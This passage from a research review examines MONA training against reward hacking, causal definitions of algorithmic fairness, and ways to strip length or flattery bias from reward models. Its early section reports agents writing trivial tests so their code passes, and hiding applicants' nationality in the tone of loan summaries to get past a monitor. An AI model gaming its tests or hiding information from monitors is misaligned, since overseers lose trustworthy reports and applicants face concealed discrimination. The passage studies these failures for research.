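The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received the same rewards at each step. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step also trained the first.

In the programming task, the model writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code to pass them. A separate copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code's score depends mainly on the share of these tests it passes. The model can therefore raise the code's score by writing easy tests.

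After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, all its tests used a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agents earned more measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on separate, good-quality tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, and they believe this affected the training in subtle ways.

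In the loan task, the model first summarises an application, and a monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The model then accepts or rejects the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predict it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

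The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score. These results come from five training runs per method.

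The monitor probably didn't cause the agent to hide nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still encoded it in the tone. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before this training, so it found the indirect method first.

The researchers also tried an environment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents experimented with such arrangements but did not settle on one, and under both training methods they ended up competing normally. The experiment therefore provided no evidence for or against MONA.

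### What the overseer has to foresee

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer arrives at a judgement. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model read each summary and decide on the loan, then used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the fixed model's decisions followed nationality. Although the fixed model never learned anything, the summary could again affect the agent's reward through the loan decision.

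This limits how much help an overseer can use. The safest approach in *MONA* is for the overseer to predict how they would complete the task themselves and approve actions that would help. The language-model experiments correspond to a less restrictive approach, in which the overseer judges whether an action looks useful if the agent continues the task. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, where people bet on the result, but traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and lead the overseer to approve the slanted summary. If the overseer waits to see the real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

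Heath tested using a learned model to provide the judgement, as might happen in practice. He trained two simple classifiers for Camera Dropbox, one to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict the exploit, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely succeeds at anything has little chance to use an exploit, so the absence of exploits here is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

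A good overseer can keep the loss of performance small. *MONA* proves that if the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn, the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert. If the approval comes from an optimal policy, the agent is optimal too. In Camera Dropbox, even very noisy approval allowed good behaviour, provided the agent looked a suitable number of steps ahead. Looking further ahead made the exploit more common.

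The loss is greater where the best strategy would surprise the overseer. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a mistake would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. A surprising strategy that wins at Go is a good one because the rules define winning exactly, but where the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, a surprising strategy with a high reward may be an exploit. For this reason, *MONA* recommends the method mainly for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and its advice to developers in 2025 was to rely on better monitoring first.

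MONA also does not prevent exploits that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also raise its reward by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good, since the overseer's approval is part of that reward. Developers can make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, but the agent then depends on the overseer's foresight for more of the task.

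## Fair decisions: cutting paths from a protected attribute

In the examples so far, the forbidden path runs from the agent's decision through some variable to its reward. Work on fair decisions uses the same tools, but the forbidden path runs from a protected attribute, such as race or gender, to the decision. For example, the aim in admissions is for an applicant's gender to have no effect on the system's decision, or to affect it only along permitted paths.

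### When the objective rewards unfairness

*Agent Incentives* defines the response incentive for this direction. A policy responds to a variable $X$ if, for some value $x$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise, the intervention do(X = x) would change the decision:

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$. Such an incentive is not always bad, since designers want an agent to respond to its shutdown button.

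Suppose a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of her education, and that affects her grades. Gender has no effect on grades. An accurate predictor uses the high school, so its predictions depend on race even though race is not an input. Using gender would not make the predictions more accurate.

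The graphical test starts by deleting the arrow into the decision from any observation that is useless to the agent once it has the others. The graph admits a response incentive if and only if a directed path from the attribute to the decision remains. In the example, the deletion removes the arrow from gender but leaves the path race → high school → prediction. The university can remove the incentive by hiding the high school from the predictor. Race itself then becomes informative, so a predictor that later gained access to race would use it.

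The paper proves that a protected attribute has a response incentive exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair, a term defined below. In that case, better training will not make the system fair, because the objective rewards unfairness. Without the incentive, at least one optimal policy is fair, although training may still produce an unfair one.

### The same person with a different attribute

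Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have had the same distribution had she belonged to a different group. Let $\hat Y$ be the decision about a person with attribute $a$ and other features $x$. Let $\hat Y_{a'}$ be the decision she would have received with attribute $a'$ and the same hidden background. The condition is

$$\Pr(\hat Y_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat Y = y \mid x, a)$$

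for every decision $y$ and every value $a'$ that the attribute can take. Checking it takes four steps:

1. Infer what the person's features reveal about her hidden background.
2. Change the attribute and keep the background.
3. Recompute everything the attribute affects, including the decision.
4. Compare the new decision with the original one.

Consider a university with two departments:

| Applicants | Apply to A | Apply to B | Admission rate in A | Admission rate in B | Overall rate |
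|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 30% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Women | 30% | 70% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 |

The overall gap of 22 points has two sources. Each department admits women at a rate 10 points lower than men, and most women apply to B, which admits a smaller share of its applicants.

The four steps also require a model of how people choose a department. Suppose each applicant has a hidden taste for B, evenly distributed between 0 and 1. Men apply to A if their taste is at most 0.7, and women if it is at most 0.3. A woman who applied to B therefore has a taste between 0.3 and 1. As a man with the same taste, she would have applied to A with probability 4/7, so her chance of admission would have been 4/7 × 0.6 + 3/7 × 0.3, or about 0.47. Her real chance is 0.2, so the decision is unfair to her.

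The decision would still be unfair if the departments ignored gender and admitted everyone at the men's rates. Her actual chance of admission would rise to 0.3, but her chance if she had been a man would stay at 0.47, because she would then probably have applied to the easier department.

Ignoring the protected attribute can introduce unfairness. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that predicts accidents from whether people drive red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simple linear version, the preference for red is $X = A + U$, where $A$ is race and $U$ is aggressiveness, and the accident rate equals $U$. A regression on both $X$ and $A$ recovers $U$ as $X - A$, so its predictions are fair. If the insurer uses $X$ alone, it charges members of that race more because they prefer red cars.

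The easiest way to satisfy the definition is to use only features that the attribute does not affect. There may be no such features for race and gender, so designers have to estimate the hidden background. Kusner and colleagues tried this with survey data on 21,790 American law students. They predicted first-year grades from admission test scores and earlier grades, and believed that race and sex had influenced all three. They built two fair predictors. One inferred a hidden "knowledge" variable behind the scores, and the other used only the part of each score that race and sex did not predict.

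The typical error was 0.873 with all the features, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.929 for the fair predictor based on knowledge, and 0.918 for the other fair predictor. Fairness therefore reduced accuracy only slightly here, provided the causal models were right. Kusner and colleagues stress that no experiment can fully confirm this.

### Which paths are unfair?

Counterfactual fairness forbids the attribute's whole effect, including its effect through the applicant's own choices, while path-specific fairness forbids only the effect along paths that somebody has judged unfair. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) reports that, among 4,526 applicants, the university admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. The difference arose because women more often applied to departments with low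 admission rates. Kusner and colleagues judge the difference acceptable if the applicants had control over their choice of department.

In the two-department example, if only the direct path from gender to admission is removed, women keep their own choice of department, and each department admits them at the same rate as men. The women's overall rate becomes 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39. The remaining 12-point gap with men comes from women's choice of department. If that path is unfair too, perhaps because teachers steered girls away from the subjects in A, the women's rate should be 0.51, the same as the men's. We can't use admissions data to choose between 0.39 and 0.51, because the choice depends on what counts as unfair.

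Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, say that whether a path is unfair depends on the domain. A fitness test that fewer women pass may be a fair way to choose construction workers but not accountants. They also cite an American court ruling that the question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. They interpret this as a question about only the direct path from race to the employer's decision.

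Even the direct path can be fair. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues describe a college that considers race directly under an affirmative action policy, but wants to block race's influence through culturally biased tests. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018), Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser would seek advice on such choices from policymakers, lawyers, bioethicists or the public. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that causal models at least make the assumptions behind people's intuitions explicit. The two sides in the Berkeley case can then see that they disagree about a single arrow in the causal graph.

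### Can anyone intervene on race?

All these definitions compare a person with a version of herself who has a different race or gender. Many statisticians object that a cause must be something one could manipulate. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that anyone who treats race as a cause has to specify what changing it would mean. A common answer is to change only the race the decision-maker perceives, for instance by putting a different name on a job application.

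Kusner and colleagues think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex are causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) replies, in effect, that somebody must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one.

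The objection matters more for some paths than for others. A real experiment can test the direct path from perceived race to the decision by changing the name on an application. It cannot show which schools the applicant would have attended, or what she would have learned there, if her race had been different. A ban on the direct path can therefore avoid the disputed counterfactuals that full counterfactual fairness requires.

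### Estimating a nearby fair world

Nabi and Shpitser turn path-specific fairness into a method for training predictors:

1. Draw the causal graph, mark the unfair paths and choose a range for their combined effect, usually zero or close to it.
2. Express that effect as a formula in the distribution of the data, which is possible only if the effect is identifiable.
3. Find the distribution closest to the real one that keeps the effect within the range.
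4. Make predictions from the new distribution.

If $p$ is the real distribution and $g(q)$ is the unfair effect under a candidate distribution $q$, the third step solves

$$p^* = \arg\min_q D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \epsilon_l \le g(q) \le \epsilon_u.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much $q$ differs from $p$. In practice, they fit an ordinary statistical model to the data while keeping the unfair effect within the range. They call the result a "fair world".

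The fourth step is difficult because new applicants come from the real world, where the unfair influence has already affected their features. The fair model therefore cannot simply take those features as inputs. Nabi and Shpitser use only the features whose distribution the third step did not change, and average over the rest. They accept that this discards information about the individual, because they consider it discriminatory to use all of that information as effectively as possible.

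They tested the method on data about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess whether defendants will reoffend. They treated the direct path from race to predicted reoffending as unfair and the path through prior convictions as fair. In an unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. When they restricted this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%. Removing race from the model reduced accuracy further, to 64.0%.

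The loss of accuracy was larger on a second dataset, where the task was to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The unfair paths were the direct one from gender and those through marital status. Accuracy fell from 82% to 72% because the fair model had to average over marital status, education and details of people's jobs.

This kind of constraint limits only an average. In the two-department example, suppose B still admits women at 0.2 instead of 0.3, but A admits them at 0.83 instead of 0.6. Weighted by where women apply, the direct effect is zero, and the women's overall rate is 0.39, as it should be. But B still discriminates against its female applicants. For this reason, Kusner and colleagues prefer an individual-level definition of fairness.

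When the unfair effect is not identifiable, some researchers delete paths from the graph until it is. Nabi and Shpitser reject this as "redefining success", because a correction in the wrong model may not make real decisions fairer. They prefer to measure the missing variables, bound the effect, or constrain a larger set of paths. Constraining a larger set works only if the extra paths do not cancel out the unfair ones.

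### From predictions to policies

Nabi and colleagues extended the method to sequences of decisions. Their example is a child-abuse hotline whose staff decide which families to investigate. Unfairness can enter through both the historical data and the new decision rule. They therefore adjust only the distributions of the protected attribute and of the features on the fair paths, such as a family's recorded behaviour. The designers can still optimise the decisions but do not control the outcomes.

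They prove a theorem that they interpret as guaranteeing that the unfair effects remain zero under any policy. This is too strong, because a policy that investigates all families of one race and none of another has a direct effect of race, however one adjusts the other distributions. Their learned policies avoid this by averaging over the attribute and the adjusted features or replacing them with random draws. But an unfair effect on outcomes can still return. Suppose caseworker visits help only one group, and hardly anyone in the old data received one. A policy of visiting everyone would then create a gap in outcomes that was not there when the designers made the adjustment.

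In a simulated problem with two decisions, the average outcome was 4.8 under the existing policy, 7.2 under the best unrestricted policy and 6.1 under the best fair policy. Nabi and colleagues also applied the method to 5,278 defendants in the COMPAS data. They scored jailing someone as −1, releasing someone who did not reoffend as +1, and releasing someone who did as $-\theta$. For most values of $\theta$, the racial gap in jailing was smaller under the fair policy than under the unrestricted one, but it did not disappear. When $\theta$ was above 3, both policies jailed more people than the original scores implied, so a designer can remove the forbidden path and still choose a harsh objective.

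### Correcting the individual's record

Chiappa and Gillam avoid averaging by correcting each person's features. Suppose one interviewer marks women down by 2 points, so the score is $6 - 2A$ plus noise, where $A$ is 1 for women. A second interviewer sees this score and gives half of it plus noise. The employer adds the two scores.

A woman scores 7 in her first interview and 5 in her second, for a total of 12. The model predicted 4 and 3.5, so her noise terms are +3 and +1.5. Chiappa and Gillam keep both noise terms and recompute the scores without the penalty, which gives 6 + 3 = 9 and 4.5 + 1.5 = 6, for a total of 15. The correction also raises the second score, although that interviewer did not discriminate. If the employer averaged over both interviews instead, all women would get the same total.

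The method relies on the noise terms being right. If the model is wrong, part of gender's influence ends up in the noise and remains after the correction. Chiappa and Gillam therefore replace the noise with learned hidden variables and penalise any difference in their distribution between men and women. Kusner and colleagues had already argued that such a penalty is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness, and that only a justified causal model is enough. Both points seem right, because the penalty can catch some wrong models, but a model that satisfies it may still be wrong about individuals.

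On the income data, the corrected predictions were about 80% accurate after 8,000 training steps, compared with 72% for Nabi and Shpitser's method. After 20,000 steps, accuracy fell to 74%, no better than a trivial classifier. Chiappa and Gillam measured how similar the hidden variables were for men and women, not how much of the unfair effect remained, so the two methods may not have been equally fair. They also added discrimination against women to the Berkeley data and trained a model to ignore it. The model was 67.1% accurate, close to the 67.9% possible from department choice alone.

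### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues ask what happens when a college optimises for its goals subject to a causal definition of fairness. They consider stakeholders who all want students to graduate and differ only in how much they value diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another feasible policy is better for every stakeholder.

An efficient policy must admit the most promising applicants within each group, down to a cutoff that may differ between groups. Suppose a college instead admits a man with a 50% chance of graduating and rejects a man with an 80% chance. Swapping them would produce more graduates on average without changing the number of students from each group, so all stakeholders would prefer the swap.

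They prove that policies satisfying counterfactual or path-specific fairness are strongly Pareto dominated for almost every distribution of applicants. "Almost every" here is a technical term meaning that the exceptions make up a negligible share of the possible distributions. The theorem assumes that the stakeholders agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on who is worth admitting at all. It also assumes that applicants' values to the college, both actual and counterfactual, are spread out smoothly, without many ties or an exact relation between them.

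To illustrate this, they simulated 100,000 applicants. Race affected educational opportunities, which affected both academic preparation and test scores, and the college saw only race and the test score. The college valued each applicant at her probability of graduating, plus 0.25 if she belonged to an underrepresented group. For every fairness definition they tested, another policy produced both more graduates and more students from that group. Under counterfactual fairness, the best permitted policy was a lottery that gave all applicants the same chance of admission. The best policy was also such a lottery when they forbade only the path from race through opportunities and test scores.

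The two-department example shows where the lottery comes from. Suppose admission may depend only on gender and department and must be counterfactually fair under the hidden-taste model.

- A woman who applied to A would also have done so as a man, so A must admit both genders at the same rate, $r_A$.
- A man who applied to B would also have done so as a woman, so B must admit both genders at the same rate, $r_B$.
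- A woman who applied to B would, as a man, have applied to A four times in seven, so $r_B = \tfrac47 r_A + \tfrac37 r_B$.

The last equation holds only if $r_A = r_B$, so everyone has the same chance of admission. In general, the college must admit by lottery whenever an applicant with any given test score might have had any other score as a member of another group. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

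The lottery does not follow if a change of race would shift everyone's score by exactly the same amount. A college could then be fair by using two cutoffs that differ by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such exact shifts are rare in practice. The lottery result also doesn't cover versions like Nabi and Shpitser's, which require fairness only on average over broader categories of applicants. Policies that satisfy those versions are typically still dominated, however.

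*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) starts from a similar problem, that counterfactual fairness often forces a policy to ignore everything the attribute affects. It treats fairness as a property of the utility function rather than of the policy. Its criterion uses the value of information, which is how much a decision-maker would gain by learning a variable.

A defender of path-specific fairness could also reject the choice of stakeholders, who care about who gets in and who graduates but not about how the college reaches its decisions. Somebody who thinks it wrong for race to count along a certain path may accept fewer graduates to prevent it. The theorem also covers only a single round of decisions. Kusner and colleagues suggest that fair lending might cost banks money at first but increase the number of successful businesses owned by women, which would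 weaken prejudice over time. They offer no evidence for this, and such an effect would not justify every lottery. The lottery is the harder result for defenders to accept, since few of them set out to abolish selection by ability.

### Is it the same as equal group rates?

Demographic parity, a much simpler definition of fairness, requires only that decisions have the same distribution in each group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. In their tests, two simple algorithms that preserved the order of people within each group did better than three designed for counterfactual fairness.

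The first claim holds in basic cases. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for the Berkeley example, provided no hidden variable affects both the attribute and the other features or decisions. The claim does not extend to path-specific fairness, which allows the university in the example to admit 51% of men and 39% of women.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows that the second claim is false. His example is a rule that scores each applicant by how many standard deviations she is above or below her own group's average. The scores then have the same distribution in every group, but whether the rule is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation $\rho$ between a person's result in her own group and the result she would have had in the other. Suppose an applicant is two standard deviations above average.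 If $\rho$ is 1, she would have been equally far above average in the other group, so the rule is fair to her. If $\rho$ is 0.5, her expected result in the other group is only one standard deviation above average, so the rule is not fair to her.

No experiment reveals this correlation, just as none reveals the correlation between a user's sessions after two different posts. Silva traces the error in Rosenblatt and Witter's proof to a hidden variable that they construct from the predictions and then treat as a real cause.

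### Decisions that repeat

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends counterfactual fairness to systems that act repeatedly. It starts from a 12-week programme to reduce opioid misuse. Each week, a reinforcement learning agent used information such as reported pain to choose a short automated call, a longer one or a call from a human counsellor. The paper cites earlier research in which Hispanic American patients often reported fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. An agent that used such reports without correcting for this difference could give these patients fewer calls from counsellors, even if its data did not include their ethnicity.

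*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) defines a policy as fair if, at each step, the distribution of the agent's action is the same as it would be had the patient belonged to another group, with her past treatments and all the noise unchanged. Designers achieve this by replacing the patient's state with a list of the states she would have been in under each value of the protected attribute. They also replace her reward with an average of the rewards she would have had in each group, weighted by group size. Neither the list nor the average depends on her actual group, so any policy that uses only the list is fair, and standard algorithms can find the best such policy.

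The designers still have to estimate the counterfactual states. The 2025 method assumes that noise adds to the state. Zhang and colleagues assume only that more noise always means a higher value, so a patient would keep her rank if she changed groups. Suppose a patient reports a pain level of 4, which is the 80th percentile in her group. If the 80th percentile in the other group is 6, her list is (4, 6). A patient in the other group who reports 6 has the same list, so the agent treats them alike. In later weeks, the method finds each patient's rank among people in her group with the same previous state and treatment. It then looks up the value at that rank among people in the other group who had the same treatment and whose previous state matches her counterfactual one.

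Zhang and colleagues prove limits on how unfair the learned policy can be at each step and on how much reward it gives up. These limits depend on the assumption about ranks, which corresponds to $\rho = 1$ in Silva's example. The assumption also lets the method avoid a lottery, because it gives each patient exactly one counterfactual state.

The definition also holds past treatment fixed. Suppose an earlier, unfair system denied a patient calls from a counsellor and her pain grew worse. Her counterfactual self in the other group also missed those calls, so a policy can be fair by this definition without making up for them.

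## Removing a chosen feature from a language model's training signal

Developers who train language models on people's preferences want a response's reward to depend on its quality, but not on its length or how much it flatters the user. This is much like a college wanting admission to depend on test scores but not on race.

The training usually starts with people who compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the score $r(x,y)$, and predicts that people will prefer $y^w$ to $y^l$ with probability

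$$\sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The preference loss measures the reward model's error on these predictions. Once this loss is low, the language model is trained to write responses that get high scores.

If people prefer complete answers, and complete answers are usually long, a reward model can predict many of their choices correctly by rewarding length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.533 between length and score in a standard reward model, although the training data contained no explicit preference for length. A reward model can learn to reward flattery in the same way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how the reward model learns a link between agreeing with people and winning their approval. The language model then learns to agree with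 users even when they are wrong.

In a causal graph, the response affects the predicted reward along two paths:

- response → quality → predicted reward
- response → length → predicted reward

The language model chooses the response, so by the graphical test it may have an incentive to control the length. The designers of the recommender removed such an incentive by cutting the arrow from the post to the user's opinion. The words of a response determine its length, so developers cannot cut the arrow from response to length. They have to cut the arrow from length to predicted reward instead, much as Holtman rerouted the arrows that led out of the input terminal.

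### Repairing the reward model

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to remove the influence of unwanted features inside the reward model. A language model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, $h$. An encoder then produces two lists from $h$. The list $z^c$ is meant to hold the features that should affect the reward, and $z^{nc}$ those that should not. The reward model computes its score from $z^c$ alone.

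A second predictor, the adversary, tries to predict people's choices from $z^{nc}$, while the encoder trains to make it fail. The full objective is

$$\min_{\text{encoder, heads}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; \mathcal L_{pref}+\lambda_1\mathcal L^{c}_{KL}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{rec}+\lambda_3\mathcal L^{nc}_{KL}-\lambda_4\mathcal L_{adv}.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{pref}$ is the preference loss and $\mathcal L_{adv}$ is the adversary's error. The two $KL$ terms limit how much information each list can hold. The term $\mathcal L_{rec}$ measures how badly a decoder rebuilds $h$ from the two lists together, which keeps the encoder from simply discarding information.

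On pairs of maths solutions like those in its training data, the factored model picked the preferred one 70.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for a standard reward model. On other maths datasets, the factored model scored 85.6% and the standard model 83.0%. The standard model did better on MATH, one of the two sources of training problems, scoring 60.2% to the factored model's 58.4%. The gains were larger in the language models trained with these rewards. The one trained with the factored model solved 74.0% of problems, compared with 67.8% for the one trained with the standard model and 72.5% for the best rival method. In open-ended dialogue, another language model acting as judge preferred responses from the language model trained with the factored model 54.8% of the time and those from the one trained with the standard model 12.1% of the time, and called the rest ties.

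Yang and colleagues ran two further tests on unwanted features. In the first, they sorted preferred maths solutions by length and compared their average scores. The factored model scored all lengths almost equally, while the other reward models gave long solutions clearly lower scores. In the second, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, preferred and rejected responses had the phrase equally often. The standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and the factored model's by 1.7. They call this a test of sycophancy, but a fixed opening phrase is much easier to isolate than flattery.

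Developers do not have to list the unwanted features, which Yang and colleagues consider an advantage, but this also means that nothing in the objective marks length as unwanted. If length helps to predict people's choices, the preference loss favours keeping it in $z^c$, and the adversary pushes it out of $z^{nc}$. Only the limit on information discourages keeping length in $z^c$, and that limit applies to quality as well. In the phrase test, when only one response in a training pair had the phrase, that response was preferred about 16 times out of 17, so the preference loss strongly rewarded the encoder for keeping the phrase. The small drop in accuracy is therefore an encouraging experimental result, but the objective does not guarantee it.

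Their formal condition, that the reward be independent of the unwanted features, is also stricter than removing a causal path. If long maths solutions are worse on average, a score that depends only on quality should fall with length, and so violate the condition. Demographic parity is likewise stricter than a ban on one causal path from gender to admission.

### When the data cannot separate two features

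*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) also uses an adversary, but specifies what the reward model should ignore. In its example, labellers who judge whether responses are helpful mostly write ordinary requests, while those who judge whether responses are harmless mostly write prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A reward model may then confuse the type of prompt with what the labeller wants.

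Their model computes one representation of the prompt and response, and passes it to one of two heads, depending on the labeller's objective. An adversary tries to guess that objective from the representation. The training objective is

$$\min_{\text{representation, heads}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; \mathcal L_R-\lambda\,\mathcal L_{adv},$$

where $\mathcal L_R$ is the preference loss and $\mathcal L_{adv}$ the adversary's error. The data do not record the type of prompt, so the labeller's objective serves as a substitute for it.

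They trained on 30,000 comparisons from a public dataset in which every prompt has labels for both objectives. This let them vary how often the prompt type matched the labeller's objective. The table gives accuracy on mismatched examples, such as a provocative prompt judged for helpfulness.

| Matching prompts in training | Single network | Two heads | Two heads and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
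| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversary helped most when 80% or 90% of the prompts matched. At 100% it did not help, because the training data then contained no examples that separated the type of prompt from the objective. The same model was 68.4% accurate on matching examples, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

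A second experiment showed the same weakness without any difference between labellers. The true reward depended on how truthful a response was and how well it followed instructions. As the correlation between the two in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on test pairs similar to the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

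Two papers propose replacing an assumption about the data with an experiment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changing the network helps only to a limited extent, and that developers should collect comparisons between responses that differ in a single feature. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) suggests assigning response templates at random, so that format varies independently of content.

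### Dividing a feature out of the policy

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and change what the language model learns from it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the standard objective for this stage. Let $\pi_0$ be the language model before the training and $\pi$ the model after it. Training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

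where the second term penalises the model for moving away from $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the original model "tilted" towards high rewards. With $\beta=1$, one extra point of reward multiplies the odds of a response by $e$, or about 2.7.

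Now suppose the reward is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, and the term for an unwanted feature $u$ is $\log c_u(x,y)$, where $c_u$ measures how strongly the response shows the feature. The tilt then contains the factor $c_u^{1/\beta}$. Developers can estimate $\log c_u$ with a score $s_u$, for example from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and train on

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda s_u(x,y).$$

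If the estimate is exact, this divides the tilt by $c_u^{\lambda/\beta}$ and leaves the factor $c_u^{(1-\lambda)/\beta}$. At $\lambda=1$, the feature no longer affects the tilt. Training still favours the feature when $\lambda$ is below 1 and disfavours it when $\lambda$ is above 1.

At $\lambda=1$ the feature still appears in the model's responses. If it is independent of everything else the reward favours, it keeps the distribution it had in the original model $\pi_0$, which serves as the baseline.

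*CoLD* (2025) applies a simple version to reward models that score the individual steps of a mathematical argument. It subtracts a term proportional to the step's length from each score, then subtracts a second network's estimate of how much wordy phrasing has raised the score.

### Explaining the feature some other way

Bhalla and colleagues show that three other methods have the same purpose, which they call "explaining away" the feature.

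**Steering** adds a vector to the model's internal activations during training to make the unwanted feature more likely. This sounds like the wrong direction, but the training responses then already look likely to the model, so it has less to learn from the fact that people preferred them. The developers remove the vector afterwards. For direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, the loss on each pair becomes

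$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta+\lambda\Delta A\big).$$

Here $\Delta_\theta$ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, and $\Delta A$ is the corresponding difference produced by the vector. At the start, $\Delta_\theta$ is 0. If $\lambda\Delta A$ is also 0, the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.5. If $\lambda\Delta A$ is 3, the probability is already 0.95, and the gradient is about a tenth as large as when $\lambda\Delta A$ is 0.

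With **inoculation prompting**, developers remove an unwanted feature from the training signal by requesting it in the training prompt, for instance by telling the model to be relentlessly cheerful. The model can then learn to be cheerful when instructed instead of in general, and the developers drop the instruction after training.

**Data filtering** removes the words or examples that teach the feature.

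To compare the four methods, the researchers planted traits in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The traits were formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence, a refusal to take sides, and a habit of using the word "goblin" in explanations. For each trait, they took 5% of the example responses from an earlier training stage, about 87,000, and rewrote them to show the trait. They also replaced 5% of the preference pairs, or 13,680, with pairs in which the preferred response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. These changes were enough to teach the model every trait. In the goblin experiments, half the model's responses to one set of test questions mentioned goblins.

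All four methods reduced the traits substantially, though by different amounts. Filtering was less reliable for the broad traits, such as formality, because it operated on single words. Removing the word "goblin" removes most of what makes a response goblin-like, but formality is spread over the whole response. The researchers did not filter whole examples because that would have removed the data they had planted.

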